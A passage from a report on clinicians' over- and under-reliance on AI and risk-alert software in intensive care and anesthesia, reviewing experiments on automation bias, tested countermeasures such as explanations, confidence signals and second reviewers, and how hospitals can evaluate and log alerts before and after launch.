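Urgency also makes advice harder to check. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes a test in which participants answered clinical questions, then searched the medical literature and answered again. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure, but by only 10.3 points under high time pressure.

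In the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues interrupted students who were looking up a drug and gave them a dose calculation to do. The interruptions had no significant effect on errors of either kind, and more complicated cases also made no difference.

These results suggest that people in a hurry rely more on advice and benefit less from checking it. It is still unknown whether they accept wrong advice more often. None of the experiments involved an anesthesiologist treating a patient whose blood pressure was falling, and a countdown on a screen does not reproduce that urgency well.

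### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also rely too little on software. The London physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If those rates held in a unit where only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would let about two unsafe ones through and stop 287 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose isn't always a mistake, since another dose may be just as good, but a hospital that counted only the unsafe recommendations let through would misjudge how its staff used the software.

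Studies of diagnosis provide clearer examples of clinicians failing to use correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, found that the language model alone outscored the physicians who could consult it. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants mostly stayed on their own side of the 25% line when the AI disagreed, whether or not it was right. The same failure occurs in practice, where clinicians dismissed TREWS alerts for patients who did have sepsis.

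Wrong advice from software can mislead senior clinicians as well as junior ones, though experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

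In a study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, experienced physicians were less prone than medical students both to follow wrong advice and to reject correct advice. The study measured each problem with an index, on which a value above 1 means that the problem predominates. The index for being misled by wrong advice was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. The index for sticking to a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice was 1.1 among the students and 0.68 among the experienced physicians. Knowing more about ear infections apparently helped physicians tell good advice from bad.

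Confidence may matter as well as knowledge. In the pathology experiment, participants relied less on the AI if they were more confident in their unaided estimates or had more professional experience. Relying less on the AI protects patients when the clinician is right, but it harms them when the clinician is confident and wrong.

Clinicians are more likely to follow wrong advice when they don't know enough to check it, when the mistake is plausible, or when the software has usually been right. They are more likely to reject correct advice when they already have a firm plan, when the recommendation departs from normal practice, or when most earlier alerts have been false, which leads to alert fatigue. A clinician can have alert fatigue with one alert while relying too much on another.

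### From planted errors to real alerts

Most of the experiments used written cases or images, and in many the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from software that recommends treatment.

| Study | Participants who saw AI or software advice | Setting | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | Written cases | Half, in one of the two groups |
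| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care physicians | Mannequin and simulated unit | One third |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 junior anesthesiologists | Written cases | One quarter |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | About one quarter |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Simulated prescribing | Half |

Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how much clinicians rely on software that is nearly always right. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust before the errors began.

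Risk-alert software is unusual because it is wrong much more often when it gives an alert than when it doesn't. In the invented sepsis table at the start, 70% of the alerts were false, which is more than the share of wrong advice in any of these experiments. But when the software gave no alert, it was right for 855 of 865 patients, or 99%. Clinicians would soon learn to question alerts, but would almost never see a reason to question the absence of one. Over-reliance on an alert with a low PPV is therefore more likely to lead to errors of omission, the type researchers have studied least.

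An alert with a higher PPV, such as the HPI popup, could produce more errors of commission. The HPI trials didn't record what each anesthesiologist would have done without the alert, so they can't show how much of the extra treatment in some trials was due to automation bias.

Clinicians treating real patients might follow wrong advice more or less often than these results suggest. A physician at the bedside has more information to help catch a mistake, can ask a colleague and faces the consequences of the decision, but may also be tired and responsible for several other patients. The London simulation included a patient to examine and a nurse to talk to, but each physician saw one patient at a time and had no deadline. Its figure of 17% is the best available starting point for dosing advice in intensive care, though the figure could well be higher on a busy night shift.

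### Loss of skill

Long-term use of software might also weaken clinicians' ability to work without it. Many writers warn of this, but few researchers have measured it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* cites evidence from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward.

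The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also measured a visual search that doctors repeat many times a day, while recognizing sepsis depends on more kinds of information. Nobody seems to have tested whether intensive care staff become slower at recognizing sepsis after years of working with alerts, or whether anesthesiologists used to HPI respond later when the monitor is unavailable.

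## Which measures against over-reliance have been tested

Researchers have tested several ways to keep clinicians from relying too much on software, but none reliably gets them to reject wrong advice. Explaining the advice has mostly not helped. Showing clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice looks more promising. Having them record their own judgment first may also help, but it takes too long when blood pressure is about to fall. Nearly all the tests used written cases, images or a mannequin, and none measured how often clinicians caught false risk alerts while treating real patients.

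### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician find the flaw in the software's reasoning and reject its conclusion. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 randomized study, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

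In some cases the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. One version rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had led to the AI's answer. When the AI was biased, the map highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Change in accuracy | AI alone | AI with heat map |
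|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

Clinicians may also fail to look at the explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the 19 physicians who wore eye-tracking glasses in the London simulation. Next to each recommended dose, the screen showed four explanations, including the five most influential measurements and the predicted effect on short-term mortality. Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 looks, compared with 704 for safe advice), but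 almost all of the extra attention went to the dose rather than the explanations.

The study was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so reading them closely might not have exposed the error. But the physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type of explanation didn't match how much they had looked at it. A hospital therefore can't use a staff survey to show that explanations help staff catch errors.

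Written explanations can improve average accuracy without making errors easier to catch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some of the radiologists had advice from the language model GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain answer.

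| Form of the advice | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63% to 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the plain answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), which may explain part of the gain.

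The result for lists is awkward because FDA's recommendation criterion favors a list of options over a single answer. A developer who adds a ranked list to meet that criterion should test whether users accept the first option too readily.

The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the plain answers 63. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, the longer version takes about 30 seconds more to read. Clinicians have time for that with a sepsis alert, but it would use up nearly all of the 35 seconds left after the median response to a blood pressure alert. Short explanations can still help clinicians choose a treatment, which is the purpose of the HPI monitor's second screen.

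### Confidence signals

A confidence signal is meant to show clinicians which advice to check. A general warning that the software "may be wrong" can't do this because it applies equally to every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a confidence signal in a randomized trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

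The treatment group also got a two-part nudge, a change in presentation meant to influence behavior without restricting choice. The first part was a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, color-coded red, yellow or green. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives only this combined result for all six cases, without separate results for the three with wrong advice and the three with correct advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was correct, scores on the cases with wrong advice must have risen by about 15 points. If it also made physicians doubt some correct advice, scores on those cases fell and the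 gain on the cases with wrong advice was larger. A hospital should see both results before copying the design.

Wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the earlier trial in Pakistan, so a nudge like this might prevent about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. DecenTrialz lists a planned enrollment of 50 for the nudge trial. An auditor could ask when and why enrollment rose above that number, because adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely.

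The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light would also be harder to build for a risk alert, because a hospital would need a second prediction from software that doesn't share the first product's weaknesses. If two sepsis models used the same mistyped lactate result, they could both produce a false alert, and a green light would make it more convincing.

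Reading a color takes perhaps a second or two, which is fast enough even for a blood pressure alert. But the checking software has to finish before the alert is due, or the alert will be late.

### Recording a judgment first

One measure is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the software's advice, so that they have something to compare it with. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings immediately. The other recorded provisional findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

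The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer overall. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital that combines this measure with a second reviewer should therefore check that judging first doesn't make the second review less effective.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment with trainee teachers. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation helped mainly when the AI was wrong, because participants who had already decided were less likely to repeat its misleading recommendation.

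*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of the downside, from a randomized trial of 70 American physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, judging first took 92 seconds longer instead of 57, a significant difference. The group that saw the AI first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored well on these cases by itself, so the trial measures the drawbacks of judging first when the advice is good. It provides little evidence of how well judging first protects against bad advice.

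Everett and colleagues gave the AI the physician's answer along with the case, and they also saw signs that this answer had influenced the AI's own, which was supposed to be independent. Alert software should therefore calculate its score before it receives the clinician's opinion.

Clinicians who form their own judgment before consulting an AI can miss its errors. The junior anesthesiologists in Guangzhou wrote down their own plans first and still missed 58 of 80 planted errors.

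Other forced pauses make the user wait for the advice or ask for it. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which such methods reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took more time. But in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed advice more often when they had asked for it, whether or not it was correct, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall performance didn't improve. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of language models in decisions, cites work in which forced steps made automation bias worse.

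Hiding a risk alert's score or suggested treatment until the clinician has answered can't make the answer fully independent, because the clinician learns the alert's main conclusion as soon as it sounds.

An intensive care unit could avoid this problem by having the physician record, at the start of each shift, whether each patient might have an infection and what would change that view. When an alert arrived, the screen would show this note beside it. The routine might also reduce errors of omission, since it requires a judgment about patients who never trigger an alert. For blood pressure, the anesthesiologist could decide before the operation which treatment to try first and under what conditions. Both ideas need testing.

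Requiring clinicians to answer questions when a sepsis alert appears would take a modest amount of time in total. At the threshold worked through above, 135 alerts at 57 seconds each would take about two hours over 50 days in a 20-bed unit. For a blood pressure alert, the median response leaves 35 seconds to spare, so an extra 57 seconds would make the response 22 seconds late.

### Training and accuracy figures

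Training is meant to teach clinicians when the software fails and how to check it. A 20-hour course didn't prevent over-reliance among physicians in the Pakistani trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced it. Giving 40 clinicians a 20-hour course would take 800 hours of staff time, so a hospital should ask for evidence of benefit before relying on such a course.

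Shorter, more specific training may be a better use of time. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the tool's benefits, limits and legal position might have stopped the scripted nurse from persuading two junior physicians to accept unsafe advice. They didn't test such a briefing. A unit could instead use its own false alerts as practice cases and ask staff what they would check at the bedside.

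Experience with the software does little to show physicians how reliable it is. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the results for 60 patients and still rated the reliability of the meaningless AI labels at an average of 3.65 out of 5.

A displayed accuracy figure gives staff information they are unlikely to work out for themselves. For the invented sepsis alert at the start, the message could be "About 3 in 10 of these alerts are correct. The software misses 1 in 5 patients with sepsis." The second sentence is at least as important as the first, because staff have little chance of noticing the patients the software misses.

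The nudge trial is the only test described here of a displayed figure, and it combined the figure with the traffic light. A figure for the whole unit can't identify which alert is wrong, and a low one might encourage staff to dismiss correct alerts too. But it is quick to read, and it suits both fast and slow alerts if the hospital keeps it up to date with local data.

### Withholding uncertain advice

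Software can withhold a risk score when required data are missing or when the patient is too unlike those in the training data. The developer can list the required inputs and set a maximum age for each, so that yesterday's lactate result doesn't count. To detect unfamiliar patients, the software can measure how far a patient's data lie from the training data and withhold the score beyond a set distance.

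In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how 259 clinicians responded to withheld AI advice, using the same kind of respiratory failure cases as the 2023 study. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong one. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers' system would withhold the prediction.

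| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 11 more than they had without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction.

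The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. The test also made withholding predictions look better than it would in a hospital. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, though about 11% of the predictions they withheld were correct. Software in a hospital has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones.

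When the AI withheld its advice, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians, so familiarity with software may not explain the difference.

Hiding the Bayesian Health sepsis flag for patients who have just had surgery could cause the same problem, because staff might take the missing flag to mean low risk. It might be safer to display "No sepsis score: recent surgery. Assess the patient as usual." The message should explain why the score is missing, and the unit should test whether staff understand it.

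Withholding a score when its input is unusable adds no steps for clinicians, so it can work whether they have minutes or hours to respond. For example, drawing blood from an arterial line briefly makes the pressure wave unusable. The monitor should then show that the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is unavailable instead of leaving the last score on the screen.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch a mistake that the first clinician has accepted. The London simulation supports this indirectly, because unsafe AI advice made physicians more likely to want help. Festor and colleagues found that physicians wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice.

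No senior colleague reviewed the cases, however, so the study can't show how many unsafe doses a second reviewer would have stopped. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, seniors would receive about 362 requests at the study's request rates, and six of those would concern unsafe advice. Many of the physicians would have asked for help without the software, so not all of these requests would be extra work, but requests alone would be an inefficient way to find the unsafe recommendations.

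A hospital could instead require a second review for a few actions chosen in advance, such as a very large change in a vasopressor dose, or withholding antibiotics from a patient with a high sepsis score and worsening organ function. The hospital should include decisions not to treat, because a rule that covers only new treatments can't catch an error of omission.

The reviewer needs to look at the patient's data before learning the alert's conclusion or the first clinician's opinion. Otherwise, the same wrong advice can mislead both of them, as wrong advice misled experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

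The live trials of remote teams and nurses described earlier tested whether another person's attention to alerts improved patient outcomes, but didn't measure whether that person caught wrong advice. A review by a second person probably takes several minutes, so it suits sepsis alerts and planned changes in treatment. In a blood pressure emergency, the anesthesiologist should treat the patient and call for help at the same time.

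### Matching measures to the time available

Clinicians may object that these extra steps delay urgent treatment. For blood pressure alerts, they are right about any step between the alert and giving the drug, because many responses are already too slow. But removing every check can lead to overtreatment, as probably happened in the Athens trial.

The hospital can do most of the checking before or after the operation. Anesthesiologists can train and choose a treatment plan beforehand, and a colleague can review a sample of decisions afterward. During the alert, the screen should add only what someone can take in at a glance. For surgical video, where a warning may come seconds before a cut, even a glance away from the operating field may be too much.

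Sepsis alerts leave more time for these steps. Taking one minute to record a judgment uses about 3% of the half hour in the sepsis specification, and a second reviewer can examine the patient while staff draw blood cultures. If the patient is in shock, the clinician should be able to skip the steps, start treatment and record the reason later. The hospital should monitor how often staff use this exception, because frequent use could mean that the steps take too long.

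In the table, "never" means that no study described here tested the measure as protection against wrong advice during live surgery or intensive care.

| Measure | Best evidence | Time cost | Suitable setting | Tested live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Heat maps recovered about 2 of 11 points lost to biased AI, which could be chance | About 30 extra seconds for step-by-step text (estimated) | Alerts with hours to spare; brief versions for choosing a treatment | Never |
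| Confidence signal with accuracy figure | Scores rose 7.6 points across cases with right and wrong advice | A second or two to read (assumed) | Fast or slow alerts, if an independent check exists | Never |
| Judgment recorded first | Less agreement with both right and wrong advice among veterinary radiologists | None to 92 seconds per case | Sepsis alerts; before surgery for blood pressure | Never |
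| Training | Physicians with 20 hours of training were still misled; no untrained group for comparison | None during the alert | Before staff use any alert | Never |
| Withholding advice | Fewer unnecessary treatments, but no fewer missed ones than with wrong advice | No added steps | Fast or slow alerts, with a clear message | Never |
| Second reviewer | Unsafe advice prompted more requests for help in a simulation | Several minutes (assumed) | Sepsis alerts and high-risk planned changes | Never; live trials of remote review measured patient outcomes |

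## Testing the clinician and the software together, before and after launch

Nobody has tested these measures against wrong advice in live care, so a hospital has to find out for itself whether its clinicians catch the software's mistakes. It can do this in four steps, starting with a run in which nobody sees the alerts and ending with a randomized comparison. It has to keep checking after launch, because staff, patients and software all change.

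### Why the model's accuracy isn't enough

Suppose two units use the sepsis alert from the invented table at the start. In each unit, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that clinicians act on | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| False alerts that clinicians act on | 10 of 95 | 60 of 95 |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert whom clinicians treat anyway | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
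| All patients with sepsis whom clinicians treat | 44 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

The software performs identically in both units, so a validation report on the model would look the same for each. A clinician reviews every alert in both units, but *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls such review insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends validating the whole pathway, including the clinician's response and the patient's outcome.

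| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Local accuracy, number of alerts, warning time and delays | How clinicians respond |
| Simulation with planted errors | Whether clinicians reject wrong alerts and notice missing ones | How they behave on an ordinary shift |
| Limited launch | Whether alerts reach the right person, and how much work they cause | Whether patients do better |
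| Randomized or stepped comparison | The effect on patients | Which part of the system produced it |

The hospital should write down what counts as passing each check before it sees the results.

### The silent run

In a silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the software processes live data from current patients but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* illustrates the value of this step with a model built to predict obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow, in infants. In earlier data, the model had a 90% chance of scoring an affected infant above an unaffected one. In the silent run, that figure was 50%, no better than guessing.

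The researchers found that the infants' ages and the side of the blocked kidney differed from those in the earlier data, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further silent data sets.

For a risk alert, the silent run should also measure alert latency, warning time, the number of alerts per shift, and the share of alerts that come before the team's first relevant order. The run needs enough events to be informative. The 20-bed unit in the example above would take 50 days to record 50 events. If the software caught 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 67% to 89%, so the unit could not yet rule out a sensitivity below 70%.

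A short run on live data may not include the worst inputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests at this stage, for example with images distorted by metal implants. Staff could test a blood pressure alert by replaying recordings of a flushed arterial line, a blocked catheter and a disconnected sensor.

The unit also has to decide beforehand whether anyone may look at the hidden alerts and intervene. Warning the team may help the patient, but the hospital then has to analyze that case separately because the run was no longer silent for that patient.

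A silent run can't test clinicians' oversight of the AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in the English health service that hid the AI's output from radiologists and clinicians. This removed the risk of automation bias, but it also meant the evaluation could not measure that bias. The team still used the results to prepare the safety case that the DCB0160 standard requires.

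Many published silent trials omit checks they could have included. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials among 891 articles. Most reported technical measures such as sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer compared the software's output with what clinicians on site established about the patient, and the trials reported relatively little about how people would use the software.

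No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. Her colleague Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory. She leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for them. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project.

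### Simulation with planted errors

A simulation can show what happens when the alert is wrong, without putting patients at risk. It should use the real screen, the real phones and the staff who will receive the alerts. Each clinician might assess six simulated patients:

- three whose alerts are correct
- one whose alert is wrong
- one who is getting worse without any alert
- one who is stable and has no alert

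The test includes correct alerts because a clinician who rejected every alert would otherwise get a perfect score. To measure the effect of a missing alert, the hospital needs a comparison group of clinicians who assess the same patient without the software. If 80% of clinicians notice the deterioration without the software and 60% notice it when the software is running but gives no alert, the software has probably made them less watchful.

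A clinician can't always recognize a false alert. For example, a patient's blood pressure may look likely to fall and then hold steady. The planted errors, such as a score based on yesterday's lactate or on a faulty sensor, must therefore be ones that a careful clinician could detect from the information available. Several experts should independently agree beforehand that each error meets this standard, because experts often disagree about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

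### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its clinicians accept fewer than 10% of wrong alerts. If they really accepted 10%, they would have a 90% chance of rejecting each one. The chance that they would reject n independent wrong alerts in a row is then:

> 0.9ⁿ

If clinicians had a 10% chance of accepting each alert, the probability that they would reject all of them is 5.2% for 28 alerts and 4.7% for 29. So the hospital can rule out an acceptance rate of 10% or more at the 95% level if clinicians reject all 29 alerts, but not if they accept even one.

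This is a hard test to pass. A team that accepted only 5% of wrong alerts would get through all 29 without a mistake just 23% of the time. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and still support the same claim:

| Planted errors | Most that clinicians may accept | Chance of passing if they really accept 5% | Chance of passing if they really accept 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
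| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

The hospital has to choose the row before it starts. If it tests 29, sees one mistake and then extends the test to 46, it gives itself two chances to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers from one clinician are not. If one clinician in five accepts every alert and the rest reject every wrong one, the unit accepts 20% of wrong alerts and should fail. That unit has an 80% chance of passing if one randomly chosen clinician answers all 29 cases, but only about a 0.2% chance if 29 clinicians answer one case each.

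Real clinicians differ less sharply, and statisticians use an approximation for the number of independent cases that the answers are worth:

> effective number = total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of planted errors each clinician sees, and ρ measures how alike one clinician's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different clinicians) to 1 (always the same). With ten clinicians, three errors each and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the 30 answers provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. The unit would need 16 clinicians with three errors each to get the equivalent of 30 independent answers. If nobody makes a mistake, the test provides no information about ρ, so the safest plan is one planted error per clinician.

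The errors should also vary in kind. If all 29 clinicians see the same faulty sensor, the result applies only to faulty sensors. The junior anesthesiologists in Guangzhou caught some kinds of error much more often than others.

If 29 clinicians each assess six patients, at ten minutes per patient, the simulation takes 174 assessments and 29 hours of clinicians' time. A unit with fewer than 29 clinicians who receive the alert can pool its results with a similar unit that uses the same screen, or test all the clinicians it has and make a weaker claim.

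Clinicians who pass the test may do worse at work. During the test they know someone is watching, and its mix of one wrong alert in four differs from what they will see on the ward.

### The limited launch

The alert then goes live in one unit, with trained users, a named recipient for every alert and someone available to switch it off. The hospital can learn whether alerts reach the right phone when rosters change, how long an evaluation takes on a busy night and whether staff invent shortcuts. Observers should watch some responses in person, because a log can't record that a nurse silenced the alarm on the physician's behalf.

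The launch will involve too few patients to show any benefit. It also tends to attract enthusiastic staff and extra vendor support, so staff may respond faster than they will later. A sensible launch period therefore continues for some weeks after the extra support ends.

### The randomized or stepped comparison

To measure the effect on patients, the hospital needs a group that gets the alert and a similar group that doesn't. Randomly assigning whole units usually works better than assigning individual patients, because fewer clinicians then treat patients in both groups. In a stepped comparison, every unit eventually switches the alert on, but at a randomly chosen time, as the Saudi hospitals in the SCREEN trial did. The analysis has to account for anything else that changed over the same months.

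Few hospitals can run such a trial alone. A trial that randomized individual patients would need about 6,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. A full 20-bed unit with an average stay of five days treats 1,460 patients a year, so it would need more than eight years to enroll that many. Randomizing whole units requires even more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to receive similar care.

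A single unit can answer a smaller question, such as whether a new screen cuts the share of false alerts that clinicians act on from 40% to 30%. It would need about 350 false alerts with each screen. At 95 false alerts every 50 days, collecting them would take just over a year.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. The search would have missed unregistered trials and those that described the product differently, and it covered all kinds of AI device, not just risk alerts. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a cleared alert has been tested for its effect on patient outcomes.

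### What to report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the early live stage, when a decision support system first affects real patients. Vasey and colleagues published it in 2022, after a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

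The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It covers the intended users and patients, how the system fits into care, how many users took part and which human factors were evaluated. A report that gives the number of patients but not of clinicians can't support a claim about oversight, for the reasons in the sample-size example.

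Other guidelines apply to larger trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including the skills users need and an analysis of errors. Evans (2026) finds limitations in how such guidelines and frameworks cover health professionals' involvement. A hospital can fill part of that gap by also reporting how many errors were planted, how many each clinician saw and how many each accepted.

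The IMPACT framework is for software that writes its advice, such as a language model that explains why an intensive care patient may be getting worse. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, developed it with 58 panelists from 12 countries and regions, most of them intensive care physicians. It has 21 items in six domains:

| Domain | What the reviewer rates |
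|---|---|
| Integration | Whether the advice fits the patient and the goals of care |
| Mastery | Clinical reasoning, honesty about uncertainty and ethics |
| Precision | Accurate, current and specific content |
| Applicability | Whether staff can carry out the advice in that unit |
| Comprehensiveness | Coverage of the whole situation, with benefits and harms |
| Timeliness | Urgency, order of priorities and when to reassess |

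The IMPACT panel dropped an item on alternative options because only 64% of the 42 voters considered it necessary, short of the required 70%. IMPACT's developers say that other items overlap with it. But FDA's recommendation criterion favors a list of options, so advice that scores well on IMPACT could still count against a software developer who wants the exemption.

IMPACT rates the text, not the clinician's response to it. A fluent message with one hidden error might score well on most items, and clinicians might find it very hard to reject. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to patient outcomes, and 25 of the 42 voters were from Taiwan. The framework could help a hospital compare written alerts before a simulation, but it is of little use for an HPI score, which is only a number.

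### What to log after launch

An auditor needs to be able to follow each alert from the software to the patient.

| Event | What to record | What the hospital can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alert created | Time, score, inputs, software version | Alerts per patient-day |
| Alert delivered | Time, device, named recipient | Delivery delay; share that never arrived |
| Alert opened | Time, person | Time to open |
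| Alert answered | Time, response, reason | Time spent on the answer; shares accepted, deferred, rejected and unanswered |
| Treatment given | Time ordered, time given, treatment | Response time; share already ordered before the alert |

The log also needs the time of the predicted event, if it happened, so that evaluators can calculate the warning time and the PPV. It should record what was on the screen and any periods when the software produced no score.

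Suppose a sepsis alert reaches a physician's phone at 3:10:15. The physician opens it at 3:14:00, accepts it at 3:14:02 and gives antibiotics at 3:40. The response time of just under 30 minutes looks good, but the physician accepted the alert two seconds after opening it. If a nursing note shows the physician at the bedside at 3:12, the physician probably reviewed the patient before opening the alert. If the physician was in another building, there was probably no review.

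*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses radiology as an example, warns that monitoring can fail when logs are incomplete or when averages hide clinically important errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording enough to reconstruct what happened, but advises against indiscriminate defensive documentation. Most of the events above can be logged automatically, so clinicians only have to enter their response and perhaps a reason.

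### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
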